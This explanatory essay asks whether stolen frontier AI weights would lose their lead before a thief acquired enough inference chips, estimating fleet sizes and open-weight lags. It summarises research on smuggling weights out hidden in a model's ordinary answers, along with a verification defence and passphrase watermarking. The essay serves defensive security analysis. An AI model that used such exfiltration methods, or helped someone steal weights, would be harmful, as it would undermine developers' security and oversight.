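# Would a stolen AI model be out of date before the thief had enough chips to deploy it widely?

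## What is the argument that a stolen model will be out of date before it can be widely used?

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large file of numbers called weights. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) for all the parameters that a model learns from its training data, and calls them the crown jewels of a developer's work. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model. Training a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but the resulting file is at most a few terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

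That makes the file an obvious target for theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for people who work on AI security, warns that adversaries who steal weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". They would not have to do the research or training themselves.

But the file is useless without chips to run it on. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and the chips an operator uses for this are its inference fleet. A small cluster is enough for a small group of users, but an operator needs a large fleet to serve millions of users or run a large workforce of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

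Fleets mix old and new chips from different makers, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) uses a similar measure when it estimates that some 3 million pieces of processor silicon made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the Chinese company Huawei are equivalent to about 1 million H100s.

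A would-be thief also has the legal option of using an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. The best of these models now come from Chinese companies, and they keep getting better.

### The premises and the test

Taken together, these facts suggest that a thief could have the file within days but the chips to use it widely only much later, when an equally good model is free to download. As an argument:

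1. Wide use of a frontier model takes a great many chips, whoever trained it.
2. The thief has too few chips for this at the time of the theft, and gains more only slowly.
3. The stolen model stays better than anything the thief could run anyway for only a matter of months.
4. So most of the model's lead has gone before the fleet to use it exists.

The argument holds if the thief's build time is longer than the stolen model's useful lead. The build time is the number of months the thief needs to bring enough chips into service for a stated level of use. The useful lead is the number of months after the theft in which the stolen model is better than any other model the thief could run. If the useful lead were six months, for example, a thief who needed nine months to bring the chips into service would never deploy the model widely while it was ahead. A thief who needed four months could use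 it widely for two months while it was still ahead.

The useful lead and the build time both depend on the circumstances of the theft. The useful lead runs from the day of the theft, so stealing a model three months before its release gives the thief three more months of lead than stealing it on release day. The lead also depends on what the thief could otherwise run. A Chinese state agency could use whatever Chinese companies have built, including unpublished models, while a criminal group would mostly be limited to open-weight models. The build time can only be estimated for a specified level of use, and it may be close to zero for a thief who already runs a large fleet for other models and can load the stolen one onto the same chips. Chips also arrive in batches, so a thief whose build time exceeds the useful lead would still get some use out of the model before it was out of date.

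The argument concerns wide deployment, so it does not apply to uses that need only a few running copies, such as a weapons team querying a model whose safeguards it has removed.

The first premise depends on how many chips it takes to serve a frontier model widely. The second depends on how much computing power the thief already has, how fast it can buy, smuggle or rent more, and how much domestic factories can add. The third depends on how many months a frontier model keeps its lead, and whether the thief can extend that time by stealing again or by training new models on the stolen one. Step 4 follows only if getting enough chips takes longer than the lead lasts.

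No published work seems to make this whole comparison. Several writers make parts of it, usually in passing, so the argument has to be pieced together from their work.

The closest to a complete version of this argument is about how long it takes to steal the model, rather than how long it takes to get chips. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls a server running a model and smuggles the weights out gradually, hidden in ordinary-looking answers to users. A very fast leak is over before anyone can react, while one that takes days or weeks gives defenders a chance to step in. If the leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the copy is complete. Their defence aims to slow leaks to this point by checking whether the model would really have produced the server's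 answers. For a one-terabyte model on servers that send out about a terabyte a day, they estimate that the defence would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200.

The argument is again that a stolen model loses its lead if enough time passes between theft and use. But here the delay comes earlier, before the thief has a working file. The thief could gather chips while the copying went on, so the two delays would probably overlap rather than add up. Rinberg and colleagues offer the loss of value as an intuition and don't try to estimate how fast it happens.

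### What the thief still has to pay for

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case for the first premise. When Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote it, AI companies had begun to get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each question, and training bigger models was reportedly bringing smaller gains than before. He considers what would follow if these trends continued. In his scenario, the computing power used for training levels off at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the amount used for each task at inference grows a hundredfold.

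Theft then becomes less worthwhile. The thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which, according to Ord, falls about fourfold each year as algorithms and chips improve. The thief still has to pay for inference, and using the model on anything like the scale of today's leading models would cost much more than training the stolen model did.

Ord also makes this point in terms of copies. According to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the chips that trained a frontier model can then run millions of copies of it at once. If every task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A thief with a tenth of the developer's chips could handle only 0.1% of the original number.

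This argument depends on training costs levelling off, and Ord says he doesn't know whether they will. He also considers the possibility that companies use the extra inference during training, for example by having a model reason at length and then training a new model to reach the same answers directly. Much of the benefit would then be in the weights, so a thief would get it too. Whether training costs level off seems to matter most for how much the theft saves. If training keeps getting more expensive, stolen weights spare the thief a growing cost, and Ord's conclusion that securing them matters less no longer follows. The thief needs a fleet of chips either way, so the first premise looks safer than the essay's argument as a whole.

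Ord observes that training works best with all the chips in one place, whereas inference spreads easily over many sites. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, describes legitimate operators running inference on rented chips and in shared data centres that are far apart. This helps a thief, who can use chips scattered across many sites instead of building one enormous data centre.

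Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND who works on computing power and AI policy, made both parts of this argument in a late-2024 ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, though he didn't quite connect them. He calls stealing weights "a shortcut". Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but someone who obtains the resulting file can reduce or even bypass their need for chips. Later he describes how a chip shortage affects a country's AI industry, for example that a developer might be able to support 1 million users instead of 10 million.

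These remarks are consistent if the first is about training and the second about deployment. Theft removes the need for training chips but not for inference chips. RAND's commentary compares this to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still build one flagship product but can't build it in volume. Heim adds that the shortage is self-reinforcing, because fewer users bring in less revenue and less data for the next model. Wide deployment also need not involve the public. Heim points out that a developer with ten times the computing power can put ten times as many AI agents to work on its own research.

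A shortage of chips seems to limit how widely the Chinese AI company Moonshot can deploy its own Kimi K3 model, even though it has the weights, the right to use them and the engineers who made the model. Moonshot published the weights, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that this lets such a company spread its influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. A thief who obtained a model's weights could face a similar shortage. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot is one company, and a government that wanted to deploy a stolen model could use chips from many.

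Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, questioned the second premise in the same ChinaTalk interview. He observed that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which would be odd if China were short of them. He thought that either the shortage was milder than people believed or demand was weak. The interview took place in 2024, before agents had added much to demand, so his observation is weak evidence about whether a thief could deploy a frontier model widely now.

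Someone can also accept the first two premises and reach a different conclusion. The essay *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* predicts that China will steal the key American models, including ones that can fully substitute for human experts, if such models arrive soon. The two countries would then have roughly equal models, and the remaining differences would come mainly from how many chips each country has, how quickly it adapts to the stolen models and how well it uses them. The essay concludes that export controls have to cover chips for inference as well as training. On this view, a shortage of chips matters because China could run fewer copies of the stolen model, even if the model stayed up to date. The timing argument is a stronger claim and also requires the third premise.

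### Why the lead might be short

Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* comes closest to considering the thief's chip supply and the model's ageing together. The post lists motives for theft, and Banerjee says he dictated it in seven minutes and polished it for an hour. It is therefore weak evidence, but its reasoning is useful.

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI on price. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers the best value for money on the market, but he expects the developer to respond by releasing its own best model and undercutting the thief. In a footnote, he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy might slow this response. Selling access publicly would also expose the thief, because a developer can train a model to react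 to a secret passphrase and then try the phrase on the suspicious service. The thief might instead sell the weights to another government for $100 million or more. Banerjee is sceptical of this too, partly because a frontier model adds little for a buyer if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

The point about price does not apply to every thief, because a government that wants AI agents in its ministries and laboratories can run them at a loss. The point about open-weight rivals applies to any thief, whatever the motive, and is essentially the third premise.

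Informed observers tend to estimate the rivals' lag in months, though the actual gap has to be measured. Andrew Lohn (2026), who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in his testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that Chinese models have tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November lists "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models.

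This is hard to reconcile with the "years of technological advantage" in *AI Security Priorities*, unless the two figures measure different things. A thief might well skip years of research and still hold a model that others match within months through their own research.

Other developers catch up partly because reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists the ways a developer with little computing power can keep pace: it can improve its own algorithms and data faster than rivals with more computing power do, copy their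 innovations, or learn from their models' outputs. Epoch AI adds that these methods close the gap only if they help that developer more than its rivals.

That catch matters less for a stolen model than for a race between companies, because the stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft. It goes out of date once rivals reach the level the leader was at that day, even if they haven't gained on the leader since. Falling costs help rivals reach that level, even if the leader benefits just as much.

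The third premise is weaker for models that nobody outside the company can use. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing such a model if it speeds up AI research. He imagines a lagging country stealing a future GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's researchers five times as productive, and using it for its own research. Lohn told the commission in April that Anthropic had not made its Mythos model available for others to try, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. The House Homeland Security Committee report finds that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. If that is right, rivals will probably take longer to match a model whose outputs they never see, and a thief would have more time to find the chips to deploy it.

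## How many chips does it take to serve a frontier model widely?

The smallest possible deployment is one running copy of the model, whose weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The size of the weights is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the file) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Kimi K3 is a good stand-in for a stolen frontier model because its developer, Moonshot AI, has published the details. The model's documentation page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each, so the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 H100s.

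The real file is a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. One reason is that Moonshot keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page lists the attention layers among them. Twenty H100s could barely hold this file, with almost no memory left for users' conversations.

Operators therefore use more chips than the minimum. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular open-source program for serving models, says that the model barely fits on one server with eight B300s, a newer Nvidia chip with 288 gigabytes of memory. It needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* recipe uses 32 H200s for one copy, with about 4.5 terabytes of memory in total. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

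The space a model takes up depends as much on the precision of its parameters as on their number. At 8 bits the same model would take up 2.8 terabytes, and at 16 bits 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits. A thief who stole a 16-bit model could round its parameters to 4 bits, but it might lose some ability if its developer had not trained it to work at that precision.

The American companies don't publish the size of their closed models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), collects estimates: about 1.5 trillion parameters for models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, perhaps 3 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and a rumoured 10 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos. Even a model with 10 trillion parameters would fit on 63 H100s, since at 4 bits per parameter it would take up 5 terabytes. A small state or a well-funded criminal group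 could probably find that many chips. So the first premise, that wide use takes a great many chips, depends on the number of users rather than the size of the file.

### Why one copy can serve many users

Running a model has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process the user's input. They can work on all the input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at the same time, so computing speed limits how fast this stage runs. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chips have to fetch weights from memory for each new token, and memory speed is usually the limit.

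Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it has many separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of them. At 4 bits per parameter, the chips must read at least 52 gigabytes of weights to generate one token.

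Serving one user at a time wastes most of the hardware. The vLLM project measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 chips of Nvidia's GB300 system, or about seven tokens a second per chip. Operators avoid this waste by processing many conversations together in a batch, so that the chips fetch the weights once and use them for every conversation. A mixture-of-experts model needs especially large batches. With 16 of 896 experts active for each token, a batch must contain 56 tokens for each expert to process one on average. This favours large installations, where an operator spreads one copy of the model over dozens of chips and sends it hundreds of conversations at a time.

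In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published figures from one day of its service, many of which are reproduced in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, and each eight-chip server in the decode stage generated about 14,800 tokens a second in total, so each server was writing about 700 answers at once.

Memory limits how many users the chips can serve in one batch. The chips store intermediate results for every token in a conversation, in what is called the KV cache, so that they don't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Somala explains in *Ban the H20* that this cache usually grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, and that the chips have to read all of it for each token they write. Longer conversations therefore leave room for fewer users in a batch.

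Moonshot designed Kimi K3 to reduce this problem. In 69 of its 93 layers, the model keeps a record of fixed size, and the cache grows only in the other 24. The dimensions on SemiAnalysis' page imply that the cache grows by about 25 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a test based on real sessions with coding agents, in which the median request contains 142,000 input tokens. A conversation of that length would occupy about 3.5 gigabytes, plus about 0.2 for the fixed-size records. Eight B300s have about 0.7 terabytes of memory left once the weights are loaded, enough for at most 200 such conversations.

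The practical number is lower. Umans, a company that serves the model, describes in *Kimi K3 from day zero* how it uses about 3 terabytes of ordinary server memory to hold inactive conversations. That memory holds 24.8 million tokens, so each token takes up about 120 kilobytes, nearly five times the theoretical figure.

Operators can also get more tokens from each chip by serving each user more slowly. In the tests behind SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, each chip handled 2,027 tokens a second when every user received 200 a second, 6,083 at 50, and 7,855 at 30. These totals include input tokens, most of which were already cached. A thief short of chips could therefore serve nearly four times as many tokens by giving each user 30 a second instead of 200. The slower speed would annoy a person waiting for an answer, but might not matter for an agent working overnight.

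### Sizing a fleet

The size of a fleet follows from a simple formula:

chips = tokens needed per day ÷ (tokens per chip per day × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' capacity that is used. It stays below 100% because demand rises and falls during the day and hardware fails. As a starting point, suppose that each H100e can process 500 tokens a second at full capacity, counting both input and output. At 50% utilisation, it processes 21.6 million tokens a day.

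A chat service with 100 million daily users, each using 20,000 tokens a day, would need about 93,000 H100e to serve the total of 2 trillion tokens a day. A workforce of 10 million AI agents, each using 5 million tokens a day, would need about 2.3 million H100e to serve 50 trillion tokens a day.

The chat load is smaller than what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, already serves. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates from revenue and prices that DeepSeek's paying customers use between 3 and 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chat service. The agent load is at least five times that amount.

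The 50% utilisation also looks reasonable. In Cunningham's model, a fleet of Huawei chips delivers 45% to 70% of its theoretical capacity after downtime and uneven demand. On the day that DeepSeek reported, it used about 227 servers on average, or 82% of its peak of 278, but it could put idle servers to other work at night.

The figure of 500 tokens a second is much less certain. DeepSeek's service processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens that day, on an average of about 1,814 H800s. Each chip therefore handled about 4,950 tokens a second, about ten times the assumed rate. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. At 4,950 tokens a second and 50% utilisation, the chat service needs only about 9,400 H100e.

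DeepSeek had some advantages. More than half of its input was already cached, and its users accepted fairly slow answers. Its models at the time also used only about 37 billion parameters per token, compared with 104 billion for Kimi K3. If the work per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters used, a chat service running a model like Kimi K3 would need about 26,000 H100e.

Other tests of the same DeepSeek models came out far lower. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens a second per chip when each user received 50 a second, though the best result at any speed per user was 1,376. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 per chip at 50 tokens a second per user. The two chips have the same peak computing speed, so each counts as one H100e. The H200 differs mainly in having more and faster memory. The software set-ups also differed, but a thirteenfold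 gap between chips with the same rating shows that the H100e is a rough guide to inference.

### What an agent's tokens cost

Agents use tokens differently from people in a chat. An agent that writes software calls the model again after each action, such as opening a file or running a test. Each call sends the whole session so far, so nearly all the input is text that the chips have already processed. *TokTier* (2026) reports that the 4,265 coding sessions in TraceLab, a public record of work by 43 developers, contained 54.9 billion input tokens and only 187 million output tokens. Of the input tokens, 95.7% came from the cache.

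Moonshot's prices suggest that cached tokens take much less computing than new ones, but still some. The company charges $0.30 for a million cached input tokens, $3 for a million new ones and $15 for a million output tokens. At these prices, the TraceLab sessions would cost six or seven times as much if nothing came from the cache. Prices are only a rough guide to chip use, but a thief who managed the cache badly would clearly need more chips.

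The cache is easy to lose. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) reports on 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions. About 93% of input came from the cache once an agent was working, but this fell to 55% when the user made a new request and to 27% after the software shortened an overlong session. In the sessions that TraceLab recorded, lost cache entries made the chips process 3.8 times as many tokens as the new input alone required.

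Still, an operator doesn't need a frontier company's engineers to get most of the benefit of caching. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a business that ran an open-weight model on its own machines with vLLM's standard caching. The business served 86.4% of input from the cache, compared with 99.3% when its developers used Anthropic's service.

SemiAnalysis tested Kimi K3 by replaying real coding sessions, so its results already include this reuse. A B300's peak 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times an H100's, so 6,083 tokens a second per B300 is equivalent to about 2,400 per H100e. At that rate, the workforce of 10 million agents would need about 190,000 B300s, or 480,000 H100e, instead of 2.3 million. The figure falls to about 370,000 H100e if each agent runs at 30 tokens a second, and rises to 1.4 million if each runs at 200.

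But 5 million tokens a day is a light load for an agent if that includes cached input. It covers only about 35 calls as long as those in SemiAnalysis' test. The average session in the TraceLab record used 12.9 million tokens. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) finds that a single request can consume 1.1 million tokens in some heavy users' sessions. If each of the 10 million agents completed one average TraceLab session a day, they would need about 1.2 million H100e. Agents that worked around the clock would need several times more.

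### How the model itself changes the answer

Two models of similar size can need very different numbers of chips to run. DeepSeek designed V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, to keep the cache very small. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports 71,955 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 a second, twelve times as many as Kimi K3. At 75 a second per user, the figure drops to 11,247, which is 2.4 times Kimi K3's. This steep drop suggests that the particular software set-up explains part of the twelvefold gap. Based on the lower figure, 10 million agents running V4 Pro would need about 260,000 H100e.

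A thief can't choose the model's design, and American companies have had less reason to economise on chips than DeepSeek has. If a stolen model had 10 trillion parameters but otherwise resembled Kimi K3, and the work per token grew in proportion to its size, the agent workforce would need about 1.7 million H100e. This estimate is crude because a developer can add experts without using more of them for each token, which would increase the memory needed for each copy much more than the work per token.

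Long reasoning also increases the number of chips needed. Ord's argument that inference would be a thief's main cost assumes that models compute for longer on each question, and today's models do. Kimi K3 always reasons before answering, and vLLM warns that setting the length limit too low will truncate answers.

Reasoning takes a lot of compute because it consists of output tokens. In DeepSeek's account, each server processed about 73,700 input tokens a second in the prefill stage but generated only 14,800 output tokens a second in decode, so an output token took about five times as much machine time as an input token. If the chat users' mix of input and output matches DeepSeek's, about 4,300 of their 20,000 daily tokens are output. Making the output ten times longer would increase the fleet needed about sixfold, from 9,400 to 58,000 H100e, or to about 160,000 for a model with Kimi K3's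 active parameters. This calculation leaves out the extra memory that longer conversations would need.

Models can use very different numbers of tokens to do similar work. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Anthropic's Opus wrote four times as many tokens as the open-weight model while producing a comparable amount of code. A thief might get the same work from fewer chips by limiting how long the stolen model reasons, though too tight a limit would make its answers worse.

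| Load | Basis for the estimate | H100e at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, 100 million users | Assumed 500 tokens/s per H100e | 93,000 |
| Chat, 100 million users | Analytics Vidhya, DeepSeek's own service | 9,400 |
| Chat with ten times the output | Same, adjusted for output | 58,000 |
| 10 million agents, 5 million tokens each | Assumed 500 tokens/s per H100e | 2.3 million |
| 10 million agents, 5 million tokens each | SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3 on B300 at 50 tokens/s per user | 480,000 |
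| 10 million agents, 5 million tokens each | SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300 at 75 tokens/s per user | 260,000 |
| 10 million agents, one average coding session each | *TokTier* for tokens, Kimi K3 on B300 for speed | 1.2 million |

The first premise therefore holds much better for agents than for chat. A well-run chat service for 100 million people might need only tens of thousands of H100e, while 10 million busy agents need at least hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions.

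### Which chips the thief has

These estimates assume good, modern chips. Somala argued that older chips still perform well at inference, because memory speed matters more than computing speed and has improved more slowly. He suggested that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the performance of a current one.

Recent tests of very large models show much bigger gaps. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 chip handled 11,814 tokens a second at about 107 a second per user, while an H200 handled 70. That exaggerates the difference, because the H200s were serving only about one conversation at a time. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison* gives a fairer picture of the H200, which handled 344 to 370 tokens a second at slow speeds per user, still below the assumed 500.

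The newest systems also have better connections between chips. A GB300 rack joins 72 chips with very fast links, which suits mixture-of-experts models because the chips constantly send tokens to one another's experts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. A thief with older chips would therefore need more H100e than the table shows.

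Huawei's chips are the most important alternative for a Chinese thief. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 of them, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, the chat service would need roughly 7,000 to 10,000 Huawei chips, and the 10 million agents would need 170,000 to 260,000. These numbers come from a model of the hardware rather than a measured service, and they apply to a DeepSeek design that suits Huawei's chips unusually well. Cunningham also estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Huawei 950DT chips in inference and eight to ten in training.

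### From a stolen file to a working service

Even with enough chips, the thief also needs inference code, the program that carries out the model's calculations in the right order. The weights alone are a long list of named blocks of numbers. Engineers could work out a good deal about the model, such as how many layers and experts it has, from the names and sizes of the blocks.

Other details can't be found there. One is the setting for how many experts work on each token, which is 16 in Kimi K3. One of Kimi K3's basic functions also depends on two constants, 4 and 25, that Moonshot lists in a separate file. The format of the input matters too, so vLLM's engineers had to reproduce a program that Moonshot uses to arrange messages and mark where each begins. If a setting is wrong, the model may still run but give bad answers, and the thief would have to guess the cause.

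Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to reconstruct an undocumented frontier model this way. Informal guesses start at many person-months and rise steeply with the number of unpublished ideas in the model. A thief would probably rarely have the weights without the code, since an intruder who can copy terabytes of weights could often take the much smaller code too. But the stolen code may not suit the thief's hardware. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's own chips as well as Nvidia's, and Google runs its models mainly on its own chips. Code written for Google's or Amazon's chips would need rewriting for Nvidia's or Huawei's.

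Open-weight releases give the best evidence of how quickly engineers can get a new model running when they have its documentation. vLLM could serve Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published the weights. Umans, which had no partnership with Moonshot, also served it from that day by combining parts of vLLM and SGLang, a similar program. But Moonshot had shared the design with vLLM's developers before the release, and Nvidia and AMD had written some of the code. A thief would get no such help from the model's developer, so one day is a lower limit on the time a thief would need to start serving a stolen model.

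Matching the developer's efficiency takes longer. DeepSeek publicly described its serving system around the start of March 2025. On 5 May, the SGLang team reported in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) that it had matched the system's performance on 96 H100s. Each eight-chip server processed 52,300 input tokens a second or generated 22,300 output tokens a second. So a skilled outside team needed about two months to reproduce an efficient service when the weights, the design and a description of the original were public.

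Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked the performance of DeepSeek's next generation of models on several makes of chip. On Nvidia's chips, vLLM and SGLang worked on the day of release in April 2026. The model also ran on AMD's MI355X, but each user received only one or two tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. AMD's engineers then replaced generic code with code written for the chip, and by day 26 they had improved throughput more than a hundredfold.

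Between the release and early June, software changes alone also raised the output of Nvidia's B200 chips by about 70% for the same electric power. An operator who launched at once would have needed about 70% more chips to match one who used the June software.

Mistakes can be hard to notice, too. Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, had code written for an internal width of 4,096, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has a width of 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the program ran without crashing but corrupted the model's calculations. Shan and colleagues eventually fixed the error themselves. A thief working in secret would have no public community to find such errors.

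Porting a model to Huawei's chips could take anywhere from no extra time to several months. DeepSeek V4 ran on them on the day of release, and DeepSeek used them to serve part of its own traffic. A year earlier, when DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software worked from the start. Huawei has clearly improved, but DeepSeek also designed V4 partly with Huawei's chips in mind. A stolen American model would not have been designed for those chips, so AMD's month of repairs is probably a better guide than DeepSeek's launch.

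Huawei's older 910C chip can't work directly with the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek's models use, so DeepSeek has converted its models to 8-bit whole numbers to run them there. The newer 950 series supports the format. Even after being ported, a model can run more slowly than a chip's peak speed would suggest. In SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, AMD's MI355X handled 1,622 tokens a second, about a quarter of the B300's figure, although the two chips have a similar peak 8-bit speed.

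AI may shorten all of this work. Models are now good at writing fast code for a particular chip, and scaling01 ranks Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 as the best at it as of July 2026. A thief could use an open-weight model for this from the start, and also the stolen model once one copy is running.

A capable state that has the code could probably get a first copy working on Nvidia chips in days to a few weeks. Building an efficient service or porting the model to Huawei chips would probably take one to two months. Without the code, the work could take many months. Most of it needs only a few servers, so the thief can do it while the rest of the chips are still arriving, and it delays deployment only if it takes longer than getting the chips. If the thief already has a large fleet, this work would take up nearly all of the build time.

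## For how many months does a frontier model keep its lead?

A stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft, so it can only go out of date relative to other models. Which models count depends on what the thief wants to do with it.

### What the stolen model has to beat

A thief who sells access to the stolen model competes with its developer. Customers will compare the stolen model with the developer's newest release, so for this purpose it is out of date once the developer releases a better one. Developers currently take about two months to do that.

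The developer's newer models make no difference to a government that wants AI agents for its own ministries and laboratories, because the government can't run them. It gains from the theft only during the useful lead, which ends when an equally good open-weight model comes out. The chips it has gathered are still worth having after that, since they can run the open-weight model instead.

Other thieves want one particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks. A stolen model keeps that ability whatever its rivals can do, but its targets get harder to attack as defenders fix their weaknesses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get equally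 good ones. A thief who stole a leading closed model could attack early in that period. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported strong abilities of the same kind in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April could have used it during those months, when few other attackers had a model with such abilities.

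Most work falls in between. A model that could write a reliable program last year can still write it. But the newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". As it aged, a stolen model would likewise miss out on the newer tasks, though it would remain useful for the older ones.

The lag of open-weight models is the best available measure of the useful lead. The models that Chinese companies keep closed, which a Chinese state agency could also use, don't seem to be much better than open-weight ones. On 20 April 2026, Alibaba released a preview of its closed Qwen 3.6 Max, and Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI gives Qwen 150.2 points on its index of ability and Kimi 151.6.

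### Measuring the lag

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. As scaling01 explains, it uses a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The method then gives each model the ability level that best predicts all its results. This allows comparisons between models that haven't taken the same tests.

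In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been behind the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026 it repeated the analysis for the year so far and found a gap of four months, or 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

To get the four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Since the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples.

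That rule is generous because it can count an open-weight model as having caught up when it is probably still worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The six-month figure seems more appropriate for a thief's useful lead, because a thief choosing between two models would run the one that is probably better.

Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so on best estimates K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. But the 90% range for K2.6's score alone runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models.

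Four months may also be too short because Epoch AI's figure compares today's open-weight models with past closed ones. The thief needs to know how long open-weight models will take to reach today's best closed model. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's models gain 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai's gain 16.2. At those rates, they would take six or seven months to gain 8 points.

Another analysis from 2026 treats 17 benchmarks separately. It sets thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. From about 110 such crossings, it estimates a current lag of four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months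 on the eight with private ones.

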